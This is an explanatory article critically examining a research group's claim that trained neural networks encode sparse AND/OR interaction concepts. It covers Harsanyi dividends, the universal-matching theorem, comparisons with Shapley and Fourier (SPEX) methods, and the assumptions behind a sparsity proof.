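# Zhang Quanshi's claim that neural networks encode sparse symbolic interaction concepts

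## How a network's output is split into interactions, and why the split always matches

A neural network uses a very large set of learned weights to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers, and nobody can tell directly from the weights why it produced a given output. Researchers in explainable AI therefore look for other ways to explain outputs. Many score the importance of each word or image region separately, while others, working in mechanistic interpretability, trace what individual neurons and circuits do. Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead claims that a trained network's output on an input can be rewritten as the sum of a few simple effects, each belonging to one combination of parts of that input, and that these combinations deserve to count as concepts the network encodes.

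Four papers present the claim. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Jie Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decomposition and was published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether the pieces behave like concepts. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR 2024, set out conditions under which the pieces must be few. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) restated the whole programme in August 2026. The terminology has also changed between versions. An earlier version of the ICLR paper had "symbolic concepts" in its title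 where the published one has "interaction primitives", and the abstract of the CVPR paper has "inference patterns" where the preprint has "causal patterns".

The claim rests on three properties. Universal matching means that the effects add up to the network's output however the input is masked. Sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects are large, and transferability means that the same large effects recur in other inputs and networks. Only universal matching holds without any conditions, but it also implies the least about the network.

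### Masking an input and reading the output

The procedure works on one input at a time. The experimenter first divides the input into n *input variables*, the units to keep or mask. These can be coarse. Zhang and colleagues picked ten words or phrases from each language-model prompt, ten patches from each photograph, and nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, from each 3D model of a motorbike.

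Masking a variable means replacing it with a *baseline value* that represents its absence. Li and Zhang used the variable's average over the dataset for tables of data and face photographs, zero (black) for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for 3D points. For language models, Zhang and colleagues replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with a fixed baseline embedding. For photographs, they overwrite a block of activations in an early layer instead of the pixels, which effectively makes that layer the input.

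Each variable is either kept or masked, so n variables give 2^n *masked samples*, including the unmasked input. Ten variables give 1,024 samples. Twenty-five would give more than 33 million, which Zhang and colleagues call computationally intractable, so they use only a few variables.

The experimenter runs the network on each masked sample and records one number, the *network output* v. For a classifier, this is usually the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. For a language model, it is the log odds of the next word. For a set of variables S, x_S is the masked sample that keeps the variables in S and masks the rest, and v(x_S) is the network output on that sample.

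### The size of an interaction

An *AND interaction* is an effect on the output that appears only when every variable in a set S is present. Li and Zhang's example is the sentence "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" mean a beginner only together. In an invented case where these two words are the only variables, the output, a score for "beginner", is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" present, 0.3 with only "hand", and 2.5 with both. The individual effects of the words add up to 0.5, so the remaining 2.0 is the effect of the pair.

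The general definition extends this subtraction to sets of any size:

I(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T)

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, which the group calls the *order* of the interaction. The sign is plus when T lacks an even number of the variables in S and minus when it lacks an odd number. For the pair this gives 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 2.0. For three variables, I(S) is the output with all three present, minus the three outputs with two present, plus the three with one present, minus the output with none. John Harsanyi introduced the formula into game theory in 1963 to measure how groups of players interact, and I(S) is called the *Harsanyi dividend*.

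An effect can be negative, and it is specific to one input. Jie Ren and colleagues compared two sentences made of the same words, "it's just not very smart" and "it's not just very smart", in a small network they had trained to judge sentiment. The set {just, not, very, smart} had an effect of −0.715 in one and +3.563 in the other. Because the same words can have different effects in different inputs, the experimenter has to compute the effects separately for each input. An effect counts as *salient* if its absolute size exceeds a chosen threshold, often 5% of the largest effect on that input.

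### Why the sum always matches

The theorem of Jie Ren and colleagues covers every set S of input variables:

v(x_S) = the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S

In words: take any masked sample, add up the effects of all the sets that are fully present in it, and the result is exactly the network's output. The empty set counts too, with an effect equal to the output when everything is masked. (Qihan Ren and colleagues, who gave the property the name "universal matching", write that constant as a separate term.) With the invented numbers for "green hand":

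| Words kept | Network output | AND effects present | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| both | 2.5 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 2.0 | 2.5 |

The proof starts by replacing each I(T) in the sum with its definition, which gives a sum of network outputs with plus and minus signs. Each output v(x_L) occurs once for every set T that contains L and lies inside S. If S has k variables that L lacks, the number of these sets with exactly m more variables than L is the binomial coefficient C(k, m), and in each of them v(x_L) has the sign (−1)^m. Adding up over m gives (1 − 1)^k, which is zero whenever k is at least 1, so only the output with k = 0 remains, which is v(x_S). In the example, the 0.2 for "green" enters the total for both words twice, with a plus in the effect of "green" and a minus in the effect of the pair.

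The AND effects are also the only effects that match the network's output on every masked sample. The theorem gives 2^n equations, one for each masked sample, in 2^n unknown effects, which can be solved starting with the smallest set. The fully masked sample fixes the effect of the empty set. Each sample with one variable present then has one remaining unknown, the effect of that variable. The samples with two variables fix the effects of the pairs, and so on up to the full input. In their supplement, Jie Ren and colleagues give this argument as an induction and conclude that the Harsanyi dividend is the unique measure with the matching property. This uniqueness holds for a given set of baseline values. Different baselines yield different effects, which match just as exactly.

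### Adding OR interactions

The group's later work adds *OR interactions*, effects that enter the output when at least one variable in a set is present. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), the matching equation has three parts: the output with everything masked, the AND effects of all sets that are fully present, and the OR effects of all sets that are at least partly present.

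This makes the split no longer unique, because there are now about twice as many unknowns as equations. For example, the four outputs for "green hand" can be reproduced with AND effects of 0.2 for "green", 0.3 for "hand" and +2.0 for the pair, or with OR effects of 2.2, 2.3 and −2.0. With only "green" present, the OR effects give 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2. The pair has a large positive effect in one description and an equally large negative effect in the other, and the outputs alone are not enough to determine which is right.

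The group chooses between AND and OR descriptions by looking for the smallest total effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) divides each output v(x_T) into an AND part, 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T, and an OR part, 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T, where γ_T is an adjustable number for each masked sample. The two parts add up to v(x_T) whatever γ_T is, so the match holds while an optimiser chooses the values that minimise the sum of all absolute effects. Of the two descriptions of "green hand", it would favour the AND version, whose total is 2.5 against 6.5. Zhang and colleagues also accept a small mismatch on each masked sample, up to 2% of the average gap between the outputs on unmasked and fully masked inputs. Universal matching is therefore a constraint on the fitting, with a tolerance, whereas in the 2021 version it was an exact identity.

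### The relation to Shapley values

The best-known importance score in explainable AI is the Shapley value, also from game theory. It gives each variable a single number, the average change in the output when that variable joins a set of others. The Harsanyi dividends show what goes into that number. As a formula, for variable i:

φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of I(S ∪ {i}) / (|S| + 1)

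Each interaction's effect is divided equally among its members. "Green" receives its own 0.2 plus half of the pair's 2.0, which makes 1.2, and "hand" receives 1.3. The two scores still add up to 2.5, but they no longer show that most of this total depends on both words being present. Anyone who used the scores to predict the output for "green" alone would get 1.2, while the network gives 0.2.

### Two tests from the CVPR paper

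Explanations of real networks are hard to check because there is no ground truth to compare them with. Deng (2025), a co-author of the CVPR paper, calls this a basic problem of the field in the talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*. Jie Ren and colleagues therefore built functions whose true patterns they knew. The first group contained 100 functions that were sums of products of 0-or-1 inputs, such as x1·x3 + x3·x4·x5 + x4·x6. Functions in a second group also contained sigmoid terms (smooth steps). For a third test, they wrote ten rules that combined ANDs and ORs over eight inputs, labelled 100,000 random samples by each rule, and trained two small networks on the labels.

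For each input with m true patterns, they took the m sets with the largest effects and measured their overlap with the true patterns as the number of sets in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They did the same for two older measures of interaction, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index.

| Tested on | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | Shapley-Taylor, up to triples |
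|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions with sigmoid terms | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Same, with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The perfect score on sums of products was guaranteed, because a product of variables that are 0 or 1 is an AND, and the formula for I(S) returns its coefficient exactly. The result therefore mainly confirms that the code is correct. The Shapley-Taylor index was also at a disadvantage, since it assigns zero to any set above its maximum order and so cannot detect a pattern of four variables.

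The results for the trained networks are stronger evidence, because those networks had seen only labelled examples and the largest effects still picked out almost exactly the combinations in the rules. However, the researchers had to choose when a pattern counted as present (they required all its inputs to exceed 0.5). They explain the shortfall from 1.00 by noting that nothing forces a network to learn the intended rule. The method also scores only modestly higher than the Shapley interaction index. Still, the results are fair evidence that the method can recover the pieces of a function made of ANDs and ORs when a small network has learned it. They don't show whether the functions inside large image and language models are made that way.

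The other test measured matching error, which is the squared difference between the network's output on a masked sample and the sum of the effects present in that sample, averaged over all masked samples. On a dataset for spotting commercials in television news, the error for Harsanyi dividends was around 10^-11. The error for Shapley values was 125.5 on a five-layer network and 130.8 on its variant with skip connections. On movie-review sentiment, with a different type of network, the errors were 1.4 × 10^-12 for Harsanyi dividends and 15.8 for Shapley values.

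These large gaps follow from the definition. By the theorem, the error for Harsanyi dividends is exactly zero, so the 10^-11 is computer rounding error. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022), a Carnegie Mellon University paper on rival interaction measures, explains why Shapley values cannot do the same: one score per variable would have to satisfy 2^n equations with n numbers, and in general no solution exists. With ten variables, Harsanyi dividends provide 1,024 adjustable numbers, while Shapley values provide ten. The comparison would have come out the same way for any network on any data, unless the function was so simple that its variables did not interact.

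### What the match cannot show

The proof does not require v to come from a neural network. Tsai and colleagues state the same result, under the name Möbius transform, for any function that assigns a number to every subset of a collection. Universal matching therefore holds exactly for an untrained network with random weights, and even for 1,024 random numbers assigned to the subsets of ten inputs, so it is not evidence of anything specific to trained networks.

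The theorem also covers less than its usual phrasing suggests. Jie Ren and colleagues write in their abstract that the explanation mimics the network on "an exponential number of different masked samples", all of which are masked versions of one input. The theorem implies nothing about a different sentence or photograph, or about the same sentence with a word swapped for another instead of masked. Computing the full set of effects also requires the network's output on every masked sample, so the match is not a prediction in the ordinary sense, although Ren and colleagues describe it as a way to predict those outputs. The theorem only re-expresses 1,024 outputs as 1,024 effects, which would be a shorter description only if most of the effects were negligible.

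The method uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks with equal outputs on the masked samples get identical AND interactions, even if they compute those outputs in entirely different ways. A lookup table that stored the 1,024 values would get the same interactions. When Jie Ren and colleagues argue that matching on every masked sample guarantees that their graph of interactions "encodes the same logic" as the network, "same logic" can therefore mean only the same outputs on those samples. Zhang and colleagues say that the interactions belong to the entire network and not to particular neurons, and they present this as a contrast with mechanistic interpretability. Their description is accurate, but a method that uses only inputs and outputs could not have traced the interactions to particular parts of the network. They also concede that AND and OR interactions are not the only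 possible representation of what a network does, and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function".

Li and Zhang recognized this problem early. They call the claim that a network encodes symbolic concepts "too counter-intuitive" to accept on the basis of the decomposition alone, and they warn that I(S) may be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the effects add up to the network's output. They reasoned that if the effects were only an algebraic device, the salient sets found in one input would probably not recur in another, so they measured how few sets are salient and how often the same ones recur.

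## How few interactions are needed, and how much depends on the measurement

If a few interactions account for a network's outputs on the masked versions of an input, most of the 2^n effects should be close to zero. To check this, the experimenter sorts the effects by absolute size and counts the salient ones. In their ICML paper, Li and Zhang used the 5% threshold and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks trained on tables of data, handwritten digits, face photographs and 3D shapes. For an input with nine variables, such as the squares of their tic-tac-toe boards, 20 to 80 interactions would be 4% to 16% of the 512 possible sets.

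Other early counts were similar. Jie Ren and colleagues needed between 10 and 100 effects to approximate the outputs of most of their networks. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found only a few salient effects per sentence in the language model OPT-1.3B. They approximated the model's outputs on masked sentences with the 50 to 200 largest effects.

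The most extensive counts date from August 2026. Zhang and colleagues examined four image networks on 1,000 photographs, the 3D-shape network PointNet on 100 motorbikes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences. With ten variables and both AND and OR interactions, each input has 2^11, or 2,048, candidate effects (half as many for PointNet, which had nine variables). The average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network, with no clear trend by model size. These counts are not directly comparable with those of 2023, because the threshold was then relative to the largest effect and is now 2% of the average gap between the outputs on unmasked and fully masked inputs.

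Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input and used them to reconstruct the outputs on all masked samples. They added one constant per input to make up for the average contribution of the discarded effects. The reconstruction captured 99.7% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.997). Unlike universal matching, this is a finding about the networks, because 100 effects could not match 1,024 unrelated random numbers this closely.

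### Why OR interactions shorten the list

The early method used only AND interactions, which describe some simple rules at great length. Suppose that the output is 1 if at least one of three words a, b and c is present, and 0 otherwise. With AND effects alone, the description is

a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc

where each letter is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. The three single words contribute 3 when all are present, the pairs take away 3, and the triple adds 1 back. That makes seven AND interactions for a rule that one OR interaction expresses. An OR of k variables needs 2^k − 1 AND interactions, so an OR of ten would fill the entire list of 1,023 non-empty sets.

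The formula for an OR effect is the AND formula with presence and absence swapped:

I_or(S) = minus the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(the sample with only T masked)

OR interactions have the reverse weakness, since it takes seven of them to represent an AND of three variables. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, a technical note, Li and Zhang (2023) therefore proposed using both kinds together and choosing the most concise mixture.

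The three-word rule shows how the optimiser divides outputs between the AND part and the OR part by minimising the total size of the effects. It starts with half of every output in each part. The AND part then has seven effects of size 0.5 and the OR part has one, for a total of 4. Moving everything into the OR part would leave a single effect of size 1, so the optimiser shifts the outputs towards that part. Minimising a sum of absolute values, a technique known as the LASSO, tends to set many values to exactly zero. It doesn't always find the shortest list of effects, but it is much easier than searching for that list directly.

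### How much sparsity comes from the procedure

This optimisation makes a low count harder to interpret, because the method selects a sparse description from the many that fit. Dividing by all 2,048 candidates also makes the share look smaller. AND effects alone can match every output of any function, so half of the candidates could be zero for any network. A count of 79.1 is 7.7% of the 1,024 outputs that the effects have to reproduce, which is still low but twice its share of the 2,048 candidates.

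The optimiser can also produce different lists for the same network and input. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the extraction twice on one sentence, using a BERT language model trained to judge sentiment and changing only the starting values of the split. The 100 largest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%. This result, published by the group itself, weakens the case for reading each item on a list as something the network encodes.

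Chen and colleagues explain the difference as two local minima with similar totals. But the total is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. Either many different splits tie for the lowest total, or the optimiser stopped before reaching it. If many splits tie, a more careful optimiser would not identify the right interactions. In that case, the number of salient interactions could be a stable property of the network even though their identity is not.

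Experimenters can also increase sparsity by changing the baseline values. Jie Ren and colleagues write that sparsity depends on the baselines as well as on the network. They started with each variable's average as its baseline, then let an optimiser shift each baseline by at most a tenth of a standard deviation to reduce the total absolute effect. On 20 samples from the television-news dataset, the learned baselines left fewer strong effects than the averages did. Because the match is exact with any baselines, it cannot show which baselines best represent a missing variable.

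### Ten variables out of many

The choice of variables also affects the count. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and use the ten with the highest average activation as the variables. They never mask the other 15, even in the "fully masked" image, so the effects describe how the network responds to the ten chosen blocks when the rest are left in place.

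Masking only a selected subset of blocks can shorten the list of interactions. Suppose the network responds to blocks A and P together, and separately to A and Q together, but the experiment never masks P or Q. Masking A removes both responses at once, so they appear as a single effect of A alone. Patterns that differ only in their unselected blocks merge in this way, and their order falls because the unselected blocks aren't counted. If the merged effects have opposite signs, they can cancel.

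In the language-model tests, the researchers selected meaningful phrases by hand and counted each one as a single variable, even if it had several tokens (words or pieces of words). If "green hand" is one variable, its special meaning no longer requires an interaction. Grouping 2,500 points of a 3D shape into nine labelled parts also hides the interactions within each part. The tic-tac-toe test avoids these problems because the nine squares are the whole input, but it is a much simpler task.

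The group uses so few variables because even twenty would require more than a million runs of the network for a single input. Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from computationally efficient. The group's counts therefore come from coarse divisions of the input, and they don't show how the number of salient interactions would grow if every word of a long prompt were a variable.

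### Noise grows with the order

Another weakness of AND effects is that they amplify noise. By definition, an effect of order k is a sum of 2^k outputs with plus and minus signs, so if each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the effect has a noise variance of 2^k · σ². A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so "noise" here means small irregular differences between masked samples that no simple pattern explains.

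With ten variables, the typical noise in the highest-order effect is 32 times the noise in one output, 32 being the square root of 1,024. If the noise in each output is 1% of the output's range, the noise in that effect is 32% of the range. For an effect of order five, it is almost 6%, and 638 of the 1,024 sets of variables have five or more members. An exact decomposition of a slightly irregular function would therefore contain hundreds of sizeable effects, even if a few simple rules accounted for almost everything else.

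Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to AND interactions in *SPEX*. The team, mostly from UC Berkeley, had earlier developed an algorithm for finding sparse AND effects, but they report that it failed in practice because the AND representation amplified noise. Their replacement, SPEX, uses a Fourier transform. The coefficient for a set of variables is an average of all 2^n outputs, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on whether an odd or an even number of the set's members are present. The averaging reduces noise. With ten variables, the typical noise in a coefficient is one thirty-second of the noise in a single output.

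For the invented "green hand" outputs from the previous section (0, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5), the Fourier coefficients are:

| Set | Fourier coefficient | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0.75 | 0 |
| "green" | −0.60 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | −0.65 | 0.3 |
| both | 0.50 | 2.0 |

A coefficient enters with its own sign when an even number of the set's members are present, and with the opposite sign when the number is odd. With both words present, the sum is 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.50 = 2.5. Kang and colleagues also give a formula for converting back:

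I(S) = (−2)^|S| · the sum of the Fourier coefficients of S and all sets that contain S

For the pair, this is 4 × 0.50 = 2.0. The factor of 2^|S| causes the amplification. Kang and colleagues avoid most of it by discarding the small coefficients before they convert.

Zhang's group had recognised the problem before SPEX appeared, and tries to solve it by removing the noise. In the 2023 technical note, Li and Zhang let the optimiser change each output by up to 5% of the gap between the outputs for the unmasked and fully masked inputs, if this reduced the total absolute effect. They presented this as a way to make the explanation more concise. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes a similar step as removing small noise, and so does *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (September 2026). Both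 papers warn that such noise "may significantly affect the extracted interactions", especially those of high order. Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted change to 2%.

Even a 2% tolerance lets the optimiser change the AND effects greatly. A fluctuation of 2% of the output range that changes sign each time one more variable is present produces an AND effect for every set, and the effect for the full set of ten variables is about 20 times the output range. The tolerance allows the optimiser to remove the whole fluctuation. This is sensible if the fluctuation is noise, but the optimiser cannot distinguish noise from a small, complicated response that the network has learned. The 2026 counts therefore show that a short AND-OR description exists within a small error of the network on every masked sample, not that the exact AND effects of these networks are sparse. For most purposes this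 weaker claim is more useful, and the R² of 0.997 supports it directly.

### Sparse interactions in longer inputs

SPEX also provides outside evidence on inputs too long for the group's method. Kang and colleagues choose masks so that the Fourier coefficients add up in small groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. They then repeat the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift either flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which variables are in its set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels, makes this identification robust. For inputs of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 words, SPEX needed about 43,000 runs of the network, a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

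The following results are for DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, on film reviews. Kang and colleagues measured R² on random test masks. The last column gives the best R² they obtained with one score per word and no interactions.

| Words in review | Fourier coefficients found | R² with SPEX | R² with single-word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
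| 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

For the longest reviews, about 80 coefficients out of more than 2^1000 possible captured 71% of the variation. The near-perfect match for the shortest reviews took 370 coefficients, on average 37% of those possible. The counts fell as reviews got longer, but so did the quality of the match, so the lower counts don't mean that longer reviews involve fewer interactions. On two question-answering datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. The settings also favoured interactions of at most about five variables. These results support sparsity as a good approximation, but at a much lower accuracy than the 0.997 for ten variables.

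In the shortest reviews, the single-word scores captured 84% of the variation, and adding all pairs of words raised this to 96%. For ten words, a description with every single word and every pair has only 56 terms, counting the constant. A list of 100 effects can include all of them and dozens of triples, so the R² of 0.997 is less surprising if the selected phrases in Zhang and colleagues' prompts behave like the words in these reviews. But in question answering, where the variables were 8 to 15 sentences, single-sentence scores captured only 38% of the variation.

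*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to get an equally good match to the model's output. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. In sentiment classification and image captioning, about 200 coefficients did as well as the full set from the trees.

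Butler and colleagues also found that the large coefficients form a hierarchy. If a set of three variables has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. They listed the sets with the largest coefficients in each function and checked what share of the subsets with one fewer variable were also on the list. This share averaged above 80% in both tasks.

Fourier sparsity differs from the sparsity Zhang's group claims. A single AND of three variables spreads over eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, while a single Fourier term on three variables needs AND effects for all eight subsets. If a few AND interactions made up most of the output, one would expect the hierarchy, since each would produce large coefficients for a set and all its subsets. Decision trees and other step-by-step rules also produce hierarchies, though, so the finding is consistent with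 the group's account but doesn't rule out others.

### The missing control

None of these measurements establishes that training makes the interactions sparse. That would require running the same extraction on an untrained network, with the same variables and tolerance, and comparing the counts. Zhang and colleagues report no counts for untrained networks or random functions. In the ICML paper, Li and Zhang trained networks on wrong labels and noisy inputs, but they measured whether interactions recurred, not how many there were.

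The control matters because untrained networks may also compute simple functions. Kang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper as evidence that networks have sparse interactions. In it, Valle-Perez and colleagues argue that the mapping from a network's parameters to its function is biased towards simple functions. If so, some of the sparsity could be present before training.

Two experiments come close to the missing control. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained an image network from scratch and tracked its interaction effects on 200 images. Early in training, interactions among many variables weakened and those among few variables strengthened. Interactions among many variables strengthened again when the network began to overfit, or fit peculiarities of its training data. This suggests that training changes the interactions, but the experiment measured their relative strength at each order, not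 the number of salient effects.

The other experiment, by Jie Ren and colleagues, compared ordinary networks with networks trained on inputs deliberately altered to mislead them. In the second group, fewer interactions accounted for the same share of the output. Sparsity therefore depends at least partly on the network, not only on the extraction method. It remains unknown how sparse the interactions in an untrained network would be, although testing this with ten variables would take only 1,024 runs per input.

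## What the sparsity proof assumes and what it establishes

Counting salient interactions in a handful of networks doesn't show why there are so few, or whether other networks would have few too. In the ICLR paper, Qihan Ren and colleagues try to answer both questions by proving an upper bound on the number of salient AND interactions for any network whose outputs on masked samples meet three conditions. They argue that well-trained networks usually should meet these conditions, and check this on a few models, but they do not prove that any network does.

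Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than the kind of network, because the proof never refers to the architecture. But the proof, like universal matching, also applies to an untrained network or a lookup table whose outputs meet the conditions.

### The three assumptions

The conditions concern ū(m), the average output over all masked samples that keep exactly m of the n variables, minus the output with everything masked. Thus ū(0) is 0, and ū(n) is the gain from showing the whole input.

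The first assumption is that no interaction involves more than M variables, so I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M. Ren and colleagues argue that an AND of 100 variables would vanish if any one of them were masked, and that such a fragile pattern would usually indicate overfitting. They also give a stricter version for smooth functions, in which all derivatives above order M are zero, but the proof needs only the condition on I(S).

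The second assumption is monotonicity. The average output over all selections of m variables, ū(m), must not fall as more variables are shown, so ū(m') ≤ ū(m) whenever m' ≤ m. Individual variables can still lower the output.

The third limits how quickly the output collapses under masking:

ū(m') ≥ (m'/m)^p · ū(m) for all m' ≤ m

Here p is a positive constant, and a larger p makes the requirement weaker. With p = 1, showing half the variables must preserve at least half of the average gain, and with p = 2, at least a quarter.

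### From average outputs to a count

The first step of the proof connects the averages to the interactions. Let A(k) be the sum of the effects of all interactions of order k, with plus and minus signs kept. A random selection of m variables contains a given set of k variables with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C denotes the binomial coefficient. Therefore:

ū(m) = the sum, over k from 1 to M, of C(m,k)/C(n,k) · A(k)

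Ren and colleagues give a small function on which this can be checked, x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x2 + x3, with five inputs of which the last two do nothing. Its order totals are 2, 2 and 1. With two inputs shown, the weights are 2/5 for single variables and 1/10 for pairs, so the average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. With three shown, it is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.9. (The paper has 1.8, because it lists one of the ten outputs as 0 instead of 1.)

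Next come the limits on the averages. Monotonicity keeps ū(m) from falling below zero, and the third assumption, with m' = 1, gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1). Every average therefore lies between 0 and n^p · ū(1). From this range, Ren and colleagues derive an expression for each order total:

A(k) = (λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n) · ū(1)

The coefficient λ(k) lies between −1 and 1, and δ is a correction to the exponent. If δ is small, the totals grow roughly like n^p, far more slowly than the number of possible sets.

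A small total doesn't yet mean few interactions, because large positive and negative effects could cancel. The paper therefore introduces a cancellation ratio η(k), the total A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of the same order. If the signed total is 3 and |η(k)| is 0.5, the absolute effects add up to 6. At a threshold τ of 0.1, at most 60 of them can be salient. In general:

number of salient interactions of order k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

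### A ripple that the assumptions permit

The expression for A(k) has a gap because δ has no fixed limit. The paper bounds δ by a formula containing λ, a weighted sum of the λ(k), which can be close to zero when the totals of different orders have opposite signs. In that case, δ can be large even though every average output stays in its permitted range.

An invented function of ten variables makes this concrete. Its output depends only on how many variables are present, and rises almost in a straight line:

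| Variables present, or order | Output | Effect of each set of this order | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 210 |
| 5 | 0.49 | −0.31 | 252 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 210 |
| 7 | 0.70 | −0.91 | 120 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 45 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.26 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

All three assumptions hold. The effect of the full set is zero, so M is 9. The output never falls, and p = 1.33 satisfies the third condition. All sets of the same size have the same effect, so effects within an order do not cancel. Yet 977 of the 1,024 effects are salient at the usual threshold of 5% of the largest effect.

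The theorem still holds here, but it gives no useful limit. The effects of order six add up to 117.6, which is 1,470 times ū(1), whereas n^p is about 21. The three assumptions therefore guarantee sparsity only if δ is also small, which they do not ensure.

In practice, the group's noise removal, here with a tolerance of 4%, would eliminate this ripple. The invented function is never more than 0.02 from a straight line, which ten single-variable effects reproduce exactly. So this function is sparse because of the tolerance, not the three conditions.

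### Checks on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, language models from 2022 and 2023. They took 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and cut each one off before a meaningful word that the model had to predict. They used ten meaningful words in each passage as the variables and left the rest of the passage in place.

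| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with monotonic averages | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Salient effects, monotonic inputs | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Salient effects, other inputs | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |
| Salient effects up to order nine, average | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
| Upper bound, average | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

The estimated p was around 0.9 to 1.5. These results suggest that the second and third conditions are common among the selected sentences. The researchers had discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word such as "the", and those for which unmasking the ten words raised the log odds by less than a set amount (1, 2 or 3, depending on the model). A sentence whose output is lower when the words are unmasked than when they are all masked cannot be monotonic, so the second filter removed some sentences that were certain to fail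 that condition. The share of all sentences that meet the conditions is probably lower.

Ren and colleagues gave the first assumption a much weaker test. They set M to 9 with ten variables, which excludes only the interaction among all ten. They also plot high-order effects that are close to zero in all three models, but those effects come from an AND-OR extraction after noise removal, which changes high-order effects the most.

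Inputs without monotonic averages had a larger number of salient effects, but still only 4% to 8% of the 1,024 possible. The theorem does not cover these inputs. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models were not fully trained on such diverse sentences. That might explain why monotonicity failed, but not why the interactions were still sparse. Some other property of the models, or of the extraction, must explain the sparsity.

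When the upper bound is calculated from measured values, the true count cannot exceed it in any network, so finding true counts four to seven times lower does not confirm a prediction. By the definition of η(k), |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| is the sum of the absolute effects of order k. The bound is therefore the total absolute effect divided by the threshold, which is the most effects that could exceed the threshold in any list with that total.

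At a threshold of 5% of the largest effect, a bound of 198 means that all the effects together are about ten times the largest one. If all 1,023 non-empty sets had equal effects, the bound would be 20,460. The much lower bound shows that the effects in these models are concentrated, but this is another measurement of sparsity, not evidence that the three conditions cause it.

### The version of August 2026

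The group's restatement of August 2026 replaces the three assumptions with two criteria, and covers OR as well as AND interactions. The first is again monotonicity, now with a strict increase at every step. The second is smoothness:

|v̄(i+2) − 2v̄(i+1) + v̄(i)| ≤ C/n

Here v̄(i) is the average output with i variables shown, and C is a constant. Outputs are scaled so that the fully masked output is 0 and the unmasked output is below 1. The expression between the vertical bars is the change in the gain in average output from one added variable to the next. The limits on the order of interactions and on p no longer apply.

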